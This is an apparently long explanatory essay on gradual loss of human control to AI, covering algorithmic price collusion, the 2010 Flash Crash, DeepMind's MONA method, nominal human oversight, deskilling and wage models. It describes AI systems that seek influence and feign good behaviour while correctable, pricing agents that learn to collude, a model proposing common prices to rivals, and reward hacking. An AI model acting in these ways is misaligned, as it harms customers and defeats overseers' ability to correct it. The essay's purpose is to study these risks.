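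Part II of Christiano's "What failure looks like" describes systems that plan strategically, so evidence for or against them has no bearing on a claim about systems that don't plan against people. Christiano supposes that training sometimes produces systems that seek influence for its own sake, because influence helps with many different tasks. By influence he means control of armies as well as the power to persuade. The systems behave well while people can still correct them, because that is the best way to keep their position. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off a chain of failures, the systems stop cooperating, and people cannot recover.

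Some of the most alarming examples in Part I may require systems closer to those in Part II. Trial and error can produce a misleading headline without any plan, but an adviser that deceives the same investor for years and keeps its stories consistent would need considerable foresight.

Christiano thinks people will most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also thinks the slow drift of Part I could be short in calendar time, because much more powerful AI would soon follow. Carl Shulman objected that people with reasonably well-aligned AI would use it to reverse the drift. The essay offers no data on either point, so experiments with simple systems are a better source of evidence.

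### Pricing programs that learned not to compete

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known experiment, in which two pricing programs repeatedly set prices at the same time in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, started with no information about the market and were not instructed to cooperate.

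Each program used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. It kept a table with a row for every pair of prices the two firms could have charged in the previous period, and a column for each of the 15 prices it could charge next. That makes 225 rows and 3,375 cells, and each cell held a score for one price in one situation. After every period the program updated the cell it had just used:

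new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit now + δ × best score in the new situation)

The learning rate, α, controls how quickly new experience replaces old. The discount factor, δ, is the weight on the future, set at 0.95 in the main experiment. Early on, a program chose its prices at random, but over time it increasingly chose the price with the highest score.

Calvano and colleagues measured how far profits rose from the level firms reach when each sets its best price in a single round of competition towards the level they would reach as one monopolist. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, with 1,000 sessions for each, the average gain was between 70 and 90 per cent of that difference. With three firms instead of two it was 64 per cent, and with four it was 56. In older laboratory experiments with people, four sellers almost never colluded without talking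 to each other, although some newer experiments with people have come closer to the programs' results.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because two badly trained programs could overcharge by mistake. To test for collusion, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period and watched the other. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival then cut its own price by about 13 per cent. Both programs gradually raised their prices again, and in most cases the price war ended after five to seven periods. The forced price cut was unprofitable more than 95 per cent of the time, typically costing the program 3 or 4 per cent of its discounted profits. The programs had learned to punish a price cut and then return to high prices, which is how economists expect a cartel to hold together.

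The experiment has several limits. At mid-range settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle down, or about eight years if a period lasts five minutes, though prices began to rise much earlier. Firms could train the programs in a simulation first, but what a program learns with one rival transfers badly to another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20, then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. The gain also fell below 60 per cent when a competitor entered and left the market at random. Both firms used the same kind of program, which may make it easier to coordinate.

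Economists also disagree about how much the result depends on the way programs explore. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes analysed programs that explore differently. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the difference comes from whether exploration is random or mechanical, and that programs which explore at random learn genuine collusion.

### What happened when the future stopped counting

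The Q-learning programs only set prices and have no aim against anyone, but they are not short-sighted. With the discount factor δ at 0.95, a profit ten periods away still counts for about 60 per cent of the same profit today. Whether the experiment shows that short-sighted systems can harm people therefore depends on what happened when Calvano and colleagues lowered δ.

The collusion mostly disappeared as δ fell to 0.35, with the gain dropping smoothly from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent. Even the remaining gain is probably not collusion, because the programs could choose among only 15 prices, and rounding the competitive price up to the next available one would by itself produce a gain of close to 12 per cent.

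As δ fell further toward zero, the gain rose again slightly, contrary to theory. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to the updating rule, in which a lower δ also makes new experience replace old experience faster. This can interfere with learning while the programs are still experimenting. The gain stayed small throughout. Programs that could not remember past prices, and so could not punish rivals, also ended up close to competitive prices.

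Theory explains the pattern. A firm that undercuts its rival gains now and loses later, when the rival retaliates, so keeping prices up is profitable only if the firm gives enough weight to future profits. The two firms' promise to keep reviewing depends on the future in the same way. In Calvano and colleagues' simulated market, that weight, δ, has to be at least about 0.4 if firms respond to a price cut with a permanent price war. Firms that give future profits no weight are not deterred by retaliation, so they undercut each other until prices are competitive.

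The pricing simulations therefore support the claim that systems which do one task, never communicate and have no plan against people can learn to act together against customers, provided they give weight to future profit. They do not support the same claim about fully myopic systems, which give it no weight. This limit offers little reassurance in practice, because few owners would want software that ignored next month's profit.

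Short-sighted programs can still overcharge by accident. In an earlier simulation, Waltman and Kaymak found that short-sighted programs without memory restricted output even more than far-sighted ones did. Calvano and colleagues suspect that these programs had failed to learn the best strategy, and note that firms would quickly drop software that performed so badly. They also cite work on pricing systems that ignore competitors. Such a system can underestimate how many customers a higher price drives away, and so charge too much. Overcharging of this kind needs no foresight, but it depends on an error that a better program would remove, so it should become less important as the software improves.

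People influence firms partly by suing them, but competition law usually requires proof of an agreement. The programs in the experiment make no agreement, so customers would pay more and have nobody to sue. However, Calvano and colleagues note that a regulator can demand a pricing program and test it in a copy of the market, which nobody can do with a manager. Automated firms could be easier to police than human ones if the law let officials demand and test their programs.

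### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany to see whether anything similar happens outside a simulation. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had bought it or when, so they looked for sudden changes in each station's pricing of the kind that software would cause. Most of the changes happened around the time the software was spreading.

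Comparing stations with and without the software could mislead, because a station might buy it when its margins were already about to change. Assad and colleagues therefore used brand headquarters' decisions to predict which stations would adopt it. A headquarters that buys software for its whole network is unlikely to be responding to conditions at one station.

Margins rose after adoption, but not at stations without a local competitor. Harrington (2024) quotes the finding that in markets with two or three stations, margins increased only if all of them adopted. In their 2020 working paper, Assad and her co-authors reported that margins rose by an average of 9 per cent where stations had competition. In two-station markets, they found no change where one station adopted and a 28 per cent rise where both did. The Marketing Science Institute's announcement of a talk by Daniel Ershov, one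 of the co-authors, put the rise at 30 per cent in markets of two or three stations where all had adopted (MSI, 2024). A margin is the gap between price and cost, so the percentage change in the pump price is much smaller. If a station earned 8 cents a litre, a 28 per cent rise in its margin would add a little over 2 cents.

Prices rose only in fully automated markets, which suggests that the programs' responses to one another mattered. If the software were merely better at judging demand, a station with no competitor should have gained too. The study uses public price data and not the software itself, so it can't show whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts or simply matched them so quickly that cutting stopped being worthwhile. It also can't show whether they took future profit into account. It is good evidence that narrow systems can raise prices when enough rivals use them,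 but it provides no evidence on whether fully myopic systems can.

### Language models as price-setters

One weakness of the Q-learning result is that the programs learned slowly, and language models are much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulated market. Each agent saw past prices and profits and could leave notes for itself. Without being told to collude, pairs of agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 periods, while the Q-learning programs had needed hundreds of thousands.

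Small changes in the instructions' wording had a large effect. Agents charged less when the instructions reminded them that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. The researchers also found in the agents' written plans that trying to avoid price wars helped keep prices high. A manager could therefore write a harmless-looking instruction and get a collusive price without knowing it. The experiment used a simulated market and a model that is now outdated, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about today's systems.

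The agents were not short-sighted either, because their instructions told them to maximise profit in the long run. They could also plan tasks, as the purchasing agent in the garden furniture company could. In later tests, planning led to more blatant price coordination. Andon Labs, a company that has AI models run simulated vending machine businesses, reported in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to competing models and that they had agreed. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. This is an ordinary cartel, which competition law already forbids, and the messages would be available as evidence.

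### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

A stock market crash is a better example of harm from systems that ignore the future. Staff of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), wrote the official report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post, reproduces most of the report's summary along with press coverage.

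Markets were already falling that day because of the debt crisis in Europe. At 2:32 p.m., a fund company, which officials identified to the press as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the fund against a further fall in its shares. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many, using human traders and programs that took account of price and time. This time it used a program with a single rule, to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

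The rule used trading volume as a proxy for the number of willing buyers. On a calm day the two rise and fall together. On 6 May high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Volume rose even though buyers were disappearing, so the program sold faster.

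The loop could make the program sell more each minute. Suppose each contract it sells changes hands 12 times. A sale of 100 contracts then creates a volume of 1,200. The program sells 9 per cent of that, or 108, in the next minute and about 117 in the one after. If each contract changed hands fewer than about 11 times, the loop would die out. The real market had many other traders, so this is only a sketch of the mechanism.

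Between 2:41 and 2:45 the contracts lost more than 5 per cent of their value, and the offers to buy them shrank to less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. Many automated systems in the stock market then shut down because prices had moved too far, leaving some shares with no real buyers or sellers. A few traded for a penny and others for $100,000. By about three o'clock most prices were back to normal. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades.

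An automatic safeguard stopped the fall by halting trading in the contracts for five seconds, and buyers returned when trading resumed. Critch and Russell credited people with reversing the damage, though people's part was the slower work of cancelling trades and changing the rules. The SEC soon introduced trading halts for individual shares in the index.

The sell program's share of the blame is uncertain. Its orders made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume in the contract, and less than 9 per cent while it was selling. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, examined trading records from that day and the three days before it. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by rushing to trade ahead of slower participants. Sarao, a trader who manipulated the market, admitted contributing to the extreme imbalance between buy and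 sell orders, and the court ordered him to pay more than $38 million, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, said in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

The sell program was completely short-sighted, and no one intended what happened when it interacted with the traders' programs. The crash shows that fully short-sighted systems can take part in a harmful outcome that no one designed, which the pricing simulations could not show. It is weaker evidence of a lasting loss of influence, because the damage was visible within minutes, the exchanges could stop trading, and everyone could agree roughly what the shares were worth. Kirilenko and colleagues think such events probably do little harm to the market's ability to allocate resources. The newspaper's readers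 have no equivalent of the five-second halt, and there is no agreed standard for how satisfied they should be.

### Making systems short-sighted on purpose

Some AI safety researchers want AI systems to be more short-sighted, because a system that does not pursue future outcomes has no reason to scheme. *MONA* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a method for training such systems, called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval.

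Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding its results, and it also credits earlier steps for what they lead to. Suppose an agent first writes the quality standards for a purchase, then chooses the supplier, and earns its reward if the supplier meets the standards. It can learn to write lax standards because they make the second step easy. People may not notice, since each step looks reasonable on its own. DeepMind researchers call this multi-step reward hacking. With more steps and a more capable agent, the strategy could become too complicated for people to recognise.

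Under MONA, the agent receives its reward for each step immediately and gains nothing from what happens afterwards. The reward is r^I + r^A, where r^I is for the step's immediate result and r^A is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In the example, the overseer would read the standards and mark them down for being lax. The agent still has an incentive to do work that helps later, but only when the overseer can see why a step is useful.

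This directly addresses the danger of a strategic planner. It may also help with pricing, since programs that ignored future profit mostly stopped colluding. But approval can make the programs' choices depend on future profit again, because an overseer employed by the firm can see that a price cut would start a price war and may approve of keeping prices high. The programs would then collude because their overseers did, even if the overseers had never spoken to each other.

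Myopic training also doesn't change what happens when many systems interact. The sell program of 2010 had no long-term aims to remove, and its owner would presumably have approved each sale, since the program was hedging the fund as instructed. The harm came from how its sales combined with other firms' trades, which no overseer inside one firm is paid to consider. The newspaper's ranking system, which optimizes only for the next click, would still fill the feed with quarrels. Choosing the headline that gets the click is a form of single-step reward hacking. The DeepMind researchers say their method exchanges multi-step reward hacking for this kind, which they consider easier to deal with.

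The overseer has to judge each step on its merits and withhold approval when a result looks good only by the measure the system is optimizing. An editor could do that for ten stories a day, but a ranking system selects stories separately each time a reader opens the app, which is too many decisions for a person to review.

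## How human approval becomes a formality

Many organisations keep a person at the end of an automated process to approve what it produces. This oversight is nominal when the approval is formally required but rarely changes the outcome. Nominal oversight often starts as real oversight and loses its effect without anybody deciding that it should. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because careful and careless approvals leave the same signature, and either might satisfy a law that requires a human decision.

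### Forty claims, then eight hundred

Suppose an insurer employs twenty people to check damage claims. Software proposes a payment for each claim, and a reviewer approves or changes it. Each reviewer receives 40 claims a day, which allows 12 minutes per claim in an eight-hour day without breaks. That is enough time to look at the photographs, compare them with the policy and perhaps ring the garage. The software rarely makes a mistake, so the insurer moves nineteen of the reviewers to other work. The remaining reviewer now has 800 claims a day, or 36 seconds per claim.

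Suppose the software processes 800 claims a day and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, which makes 16 errors. A reviewer who spends 12 minutes on a claim catches three errors out of four, so the twenty reviewers used to catch 12 a day. The one remaining reviewer can still read 40 claims properly if she approves the other 760 unread. If she picks the 40 at random, they contain 0.8 errors on average and she catches 0.6, which is less than 4 per cent of the 16. She reads those 40 as carefully as before, and a human still approves every payment.

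If she instead spent 36 seconds on every claim, she would probably notice an extra zero but not a photograph of the wrong car. Disagreeing with the software also takes longer than agreeing with it. Approval takes one click, but suppose each change requires a written reason that takes ten minutes. If she somehow spotted all 16 errors, explaining them would take a third of her day and leave 24 seconds for each of the other claims. She would also be blamed more for changing a correct payment, which would be entirely her mistake, than for missing one software error among 800 claims.

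### Three comments a month

Code review at software companies works much like the insurer's claims desk. A programmer submits a change as a "pull request", and traditionally a colleague reads it before the company merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored.

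By the tenth month, when the company reached its target, it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share checked by an automated reviewer rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of all pull requests that received a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

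The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without writing anything. Like the insurer's reviewer, these reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention and to have approved the extra pull requests without giving them any.

A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a reviewer may find nothing to criticise. There is also evidence that reviewers still take care over AI-authored code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-authored ones received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to a decision. The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, though defects and hard-to-maintain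 code may take longer to show up. The study covered one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and other companies may have changed less.

The chief technology officer couldn't have learned any of this from his measure, merged pull requests, because the count goes up by one whether or not a person has read the change.

### Approving out of habit

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally used to ask its user's permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of these requests. That figure doesn't show whether users reviewed the requests carefully, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them too.

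Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests.

Because the experimenters knew the right answer, this is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so a careless click had little consequence for them, and programmers protecting their own work may do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the figures to justify replacing the requests with an automated check. Fatigue can explain only part of the failure, because more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early on.

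Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented for a whole piece of work, but behaved quite differently when asked to permit a single step. A plan covers what the work should achieve, and users often have an opinion about that. A permission request interrupts them over one step, and may be the sixtieth request that day. Many users had already found ways to avoid these requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

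Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions and compared users with different amounts of experience. New users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with some 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 per cent compared with 5 per cent for beginners. They may have watched the work and stepped in when it went wrong instead of checking each step, which could be better supervision. The data aren't enough to confirm this, because experienced users may set harder tasks, and a count of interruptions doesn't include the mistakes that nobody noticed.

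### Starting from the system's answer

Even a reviewer with plenty of time has to form a view after seeing what the system proposes, and may show automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard contrary information. Sánchez (2026) reviews the evidence for this bias among doctors in *Augmentation or erosion?*

In the clearest experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The researchers had made up the suggestions, which were wrong far more often than those of real systems, and no patient's treatment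 depended on the ratings. The experiment therefore shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in hospitals.

Doctors also follow bad advice from people. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same incorrect advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. But AI increases the amount of advice, since no human expert advises on 800 cases a day.

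A system can also mislead by failing to flag a problem. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The study was small, and its organisers had deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

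Some failures are invisible to anyone who looks at one case at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anybody had evaluated it independently. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor could tell that a particular alert was false, but would have needed the records of thousands of patients to know how often the model was wrong.

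### RAND's model of who decides

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to make this kind of loss measurable. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members get their way whenever they agree, and a decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

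In a hypothetical town, a committee of five people awards building contracts by majority vote. Any three members can decide, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all made up of people. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI can reduce human control, and each would affect the committee differently.

Human disenfranchisement means fewer people take part in decisions. If two members of a five-member town council retire and the town leaves their seats empty, any two of the remaining three can decide. If the town then lets software award all the small contracts by itself, no person takes part in those decisions.

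AI enfranchisement means that AI systems gain decision-making power of their own. Suppose two systems take over the retired members' seats. There are again ten minimal coalitions, but only one is all people. Six contain two people and one system, and three contain one person and both systems. The three people can still outvote the systems, but only if they all agree. If a system takes a third seat, the systems can outvote the two remaining people.

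Agenda control keeps all five members on the committee but limits what they can choose. Suppose thirty builders bid for a contract and software draws up a shortlist of two. Any three members can still choose either of the two, but no majority can give the contract to one of the other 28. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three, because people would not know about the options that the AI had excluded.

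A case in Sánchez comes close to agenda control. An American health-care algorithm chose patients for extra care, using past spending as a proxy for how ill they were. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm passed over many Black patients. In a simulation that replaced spending with a direct measure of illness, the share of Black patients among those chosen rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Staff could have checked every name on the list and found each one reasonable without learning which patients the algorithm had left out.

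In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. A human junta would also fit that description, so whether it describes control by AI depends on who belongs to the coalition. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave such a state: the AI systems in control would have to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing the systems from many institutions at once would be costly and complicated. If no system has ambitions of its own, the lost skills and the cost of removal are the more important obstacles.

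The mathematics describes how control could shift but provides no evidence that it is shifting. It also handles nominal oversight poorly. The insurer's rules let its reviewer overrule the software on all 800 claims, so anyone who worked out the decisive coalitions from those rules would conclude that she decides everything. Boudreaux's practical warning signs suit her case better. He would look at how often people override the AI, how much time they have for each decision and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how adopting a new model affects human decision-making in organisations.

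### Do reviewers lose the skill to disagree?

A reviewer needs to know the work to overrule a system, and people may forget work that they no longer do. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight suspicious growths. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without the software. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after.

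The drop was statistically significant, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. But the study covered only a few months and did not randomise doctors or patients, so something else, such as the mix of patients, could have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), urged caution about concluding that AI alone was responsible.

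A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had the software, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

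| | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced doctors** | 31.9 per cent | 39.5 per cent | 36.3 per cent |
| **Experienced doctors** | 28.3 per cent | 26.7 per cent | 27.2 per cent |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their rate looked higher after its removal than at the start, but the difference nearly disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had carried out each examination, so there was no clear sign that these doctors' skill had changed. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed at any stage.

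The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The software didn't improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' results, so they may have had little reason to rely on it. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest growths, which make up much of what such software helps doctors find. The uncertainty is wide enough that an experienced doctor's odds of finding a polyp could have fallen by up to 24 per cent. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, also reports a reassuring sign for this kind of software. The evidence makes skill loss from working with AI a possibility worth measuring, but does not establish it.

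People can lose a skill without losing any influence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The loss matters if people need the skill to judge what the system tells them, or to do without it. The owner of the garden furniture shops could no longer do without the system once nobody on her staff knew the other timber suppliers.

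Skills can also disappear from a whole profession. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes a theoretical model in which AI gives such good answers that people put less effort into learning. Because their learning also added to shared knowledge, that knowledge shrinks. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off, and a community may reach a tipping point once shared knowledge falls below a critical level. This result comes from the model's assumptions rather than from observation, but it suggests that a system's accuracy is not enough to show that relying on it is safe.

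### Handing over one's own decisions

People also approve AI proposals in their private lives, where no employer sets the pace. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written the paper that named gradual disempowerment, and the other two worked at Anthropic.

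A person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Someone who asks an AI to write a public comment on plans to clear a forest, and submits it although it misstates their view, is disempowered to some extent, even though they could have written the comment themselves.

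A conversation rarely reveals what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for such harm. Claude models screened the conversations and rated this potential from none to severe. In a check, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort a user's beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. These last two figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets following the AI's advice has no particular reason to go back and tell it.

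About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development. In some conversations the AI wrote complete romantic messages and advised when to send them, and users appeared to send them unchanged. A few users came back and expressed regret, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

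Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Developers use ratings like these to train models, so a model could learn to encourage people to defer to it, much as the newspaper's ranking system learned to favour quarrels. These conversations also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, but a change in who leaves feedback might explain the increase.

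This evidence is about individuals and applies only indirectly to institutions. Sharma and colleagues link the two by suggesting that before AI systems compete with people directly, people will compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they are faster, and their members mostly pass on what the AI suggests, important work could come to express values that nobody on the team holds. The conversations do not show this happening in workplaces, and the low rate in software development, the largest category of use, gives some reason to doubt it. But a programmer who approves code unread would not count as disempowered in this study unless the result conflicted with what the programmer believed or valued.

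### When delegation frees attention

Suppose the insurer's software instead sends the reviewer only the 40 claims with its lowest confidence scores, and these contain 12 of the 16 errors. With 12 minutes for each claim, she catches 9 errors, compared with 0.6 when she read 40 claims at random and 12 when there were twenty reviewers. This works only if the software's confidence tends to be lower on the claims it gets wrong. If it is just as high on those as on the rest, she is back to catching 0.6.

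Breast screening in Sweden is the strongest real example. The MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to the usual reading of their scans by two radiologists or to a system in which AI sorted the scans by risk, so that most needed only one reader. With AI support, radiologists had 44 per cent less reading work and detected more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, a possible sign of missed cases, were no more common. Less human review was at least as good on the outcomes measured, which did not include deaths or unnecessary treatment.

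Sánchez hypothesises that AI helps most where its output is easy to check. A radiologist can look at the spot the software has marked, but checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a trial of 50 doctors on difficult written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors' involvement apparently made the outcome worse, so human review can make a difference without improving the result. Someone who cared only about accuracy in such cases might prefer to drop human review, but would then give up the power to insist on a different outcome.

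The rate at which people override a system is the easiest thing to count, but it doesn't show whether they are delegating well or overseeing in name only. A reviewer who changes 2 per cent of decisions may be correcting the software's errors or picking claims at random, and a rate of zero could mean a perfect system or a reviewer who has stopped reading. Planting errors, as in Anthropic's experiment, is much more informative, especially if an organisation repeats the test as the workload grows. If the reviewer still catches most serious errors at 800 claims a day, the software has freed her attention, and if she catches hardly any, her approval is a formality. Having her work regularly without the software would show whether she could still do the job, which is what the Polish and Norwegian studies tried to measure.

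Both checks concern errors, but influence also includes the power to set new goals. An organisation could test that power by changing a policy and timing how long the change takes to have an effect. For example, the insurer's board might decide to treat customers more generously after floods, a break from the pattern in all the old data. If the staff can say which claims the new policy affects, get the software to apply it and confirm a month later that it did, people still control the claims department, however few claims they read. If the board has to ask the software whether its instruction has taken effect, and nobody can check the answer, employing more people to click "approve" would not restore the board's influence.

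## What changes when firms and states stop needing people

The insurer's board could lose control of its claims department and still need customers, because their premiums fund the company. That need gives customers some protection even if nobody at the company understands the software. Implicit alignment consists of needs like this one, and it would weaken if firms and governments could get money, work and security without most people.

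### From wages to what gets made

Kulveit and colleagues start from the United States, where about 60 per cent of economic output pays for work and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Consumer spending's share was about 68 per cent in 2025. Firms design kitchens, films and holidays for people on ordinary wages because those people have most of the money.

Suppose an economy with no government or foreign trade produces 100 units a year. Workers receive 60 and spend 95 per cent of it. The owners of firms and machines receive 40, spend 30 per cent of it and invest the rest. AI then raises output to 400, while the workers' share falls from 60 to 20 per cent.

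| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Output** | 100 | 400 |
| **Wages** | 60 | 80 |
| **Workers buy** | 57 (57 per cent of output) | 76 (19 per cent) |
| **Owners buy** | 12 (12 per cent) | 96 (24 per cent) |
| **New machines and buildings** | 31 (31 per cent) | 228 (57 per cent) |

The workers can buy a third more than before, and most of them would say that life had improved. But a firm deciding what to develop next would now think first of the owners and the companies building data centres. This is relative disempowerment. Investment does serve consumers in the end, since firms build factories to sell what they make, but in this economy most of the eventual buyers would be owners.

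Workers would also find it harder to influence firms deliberately. If they all joined a boycott, they could withhold 57 per cent of spending in the old economy and 19 per cent in the new one. Strikes would weaken even more, because a firm that can run without its workers can wait for them to come back.

### Wages that rise before they collapse

How far wages fall depends on how many tasks machines take over and how fast owners build machines. Korinek and Suh (2024) model both in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task people can.

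Korinek and Suh's model divides all work into tiny tasks of differing complexity. People can do all of them, and machines can do those below a threshold that rises as computing improves. Production needs every kind of task, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. Korinek and Suh assume that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input to production can replace another, is below 1, so replacement is difficult.

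If the elasticity is 0.5 and there is one unit of labour, the wage in their model works out as

(1 − Φ)² / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²)²

Here Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the amount of machinery, and a wage of 1 is what workers earn with no automation. The table assumes ten units of machinery for each unit of labour.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
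|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11 per cent |
| 91 per cent or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9 per cent |

Automation makes the economy more productive, which raises wages, but it also crowds workers into the remaining tasks, which lowers them. Up to about 70 per cent automation, the first effect is stronger and wages more than quadruple, so workers would have little reason to expect a fall. Wages then fall by nearly four fifths while output keeps growing.

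Wages finish collapsing when machines can do about 91 per cent of tasks. There are more workers than the remaining 9 per cent need, so some have to compete with machines on the other tasks. Since any employer can hire from this surplus, every worker earns only what a machine would.

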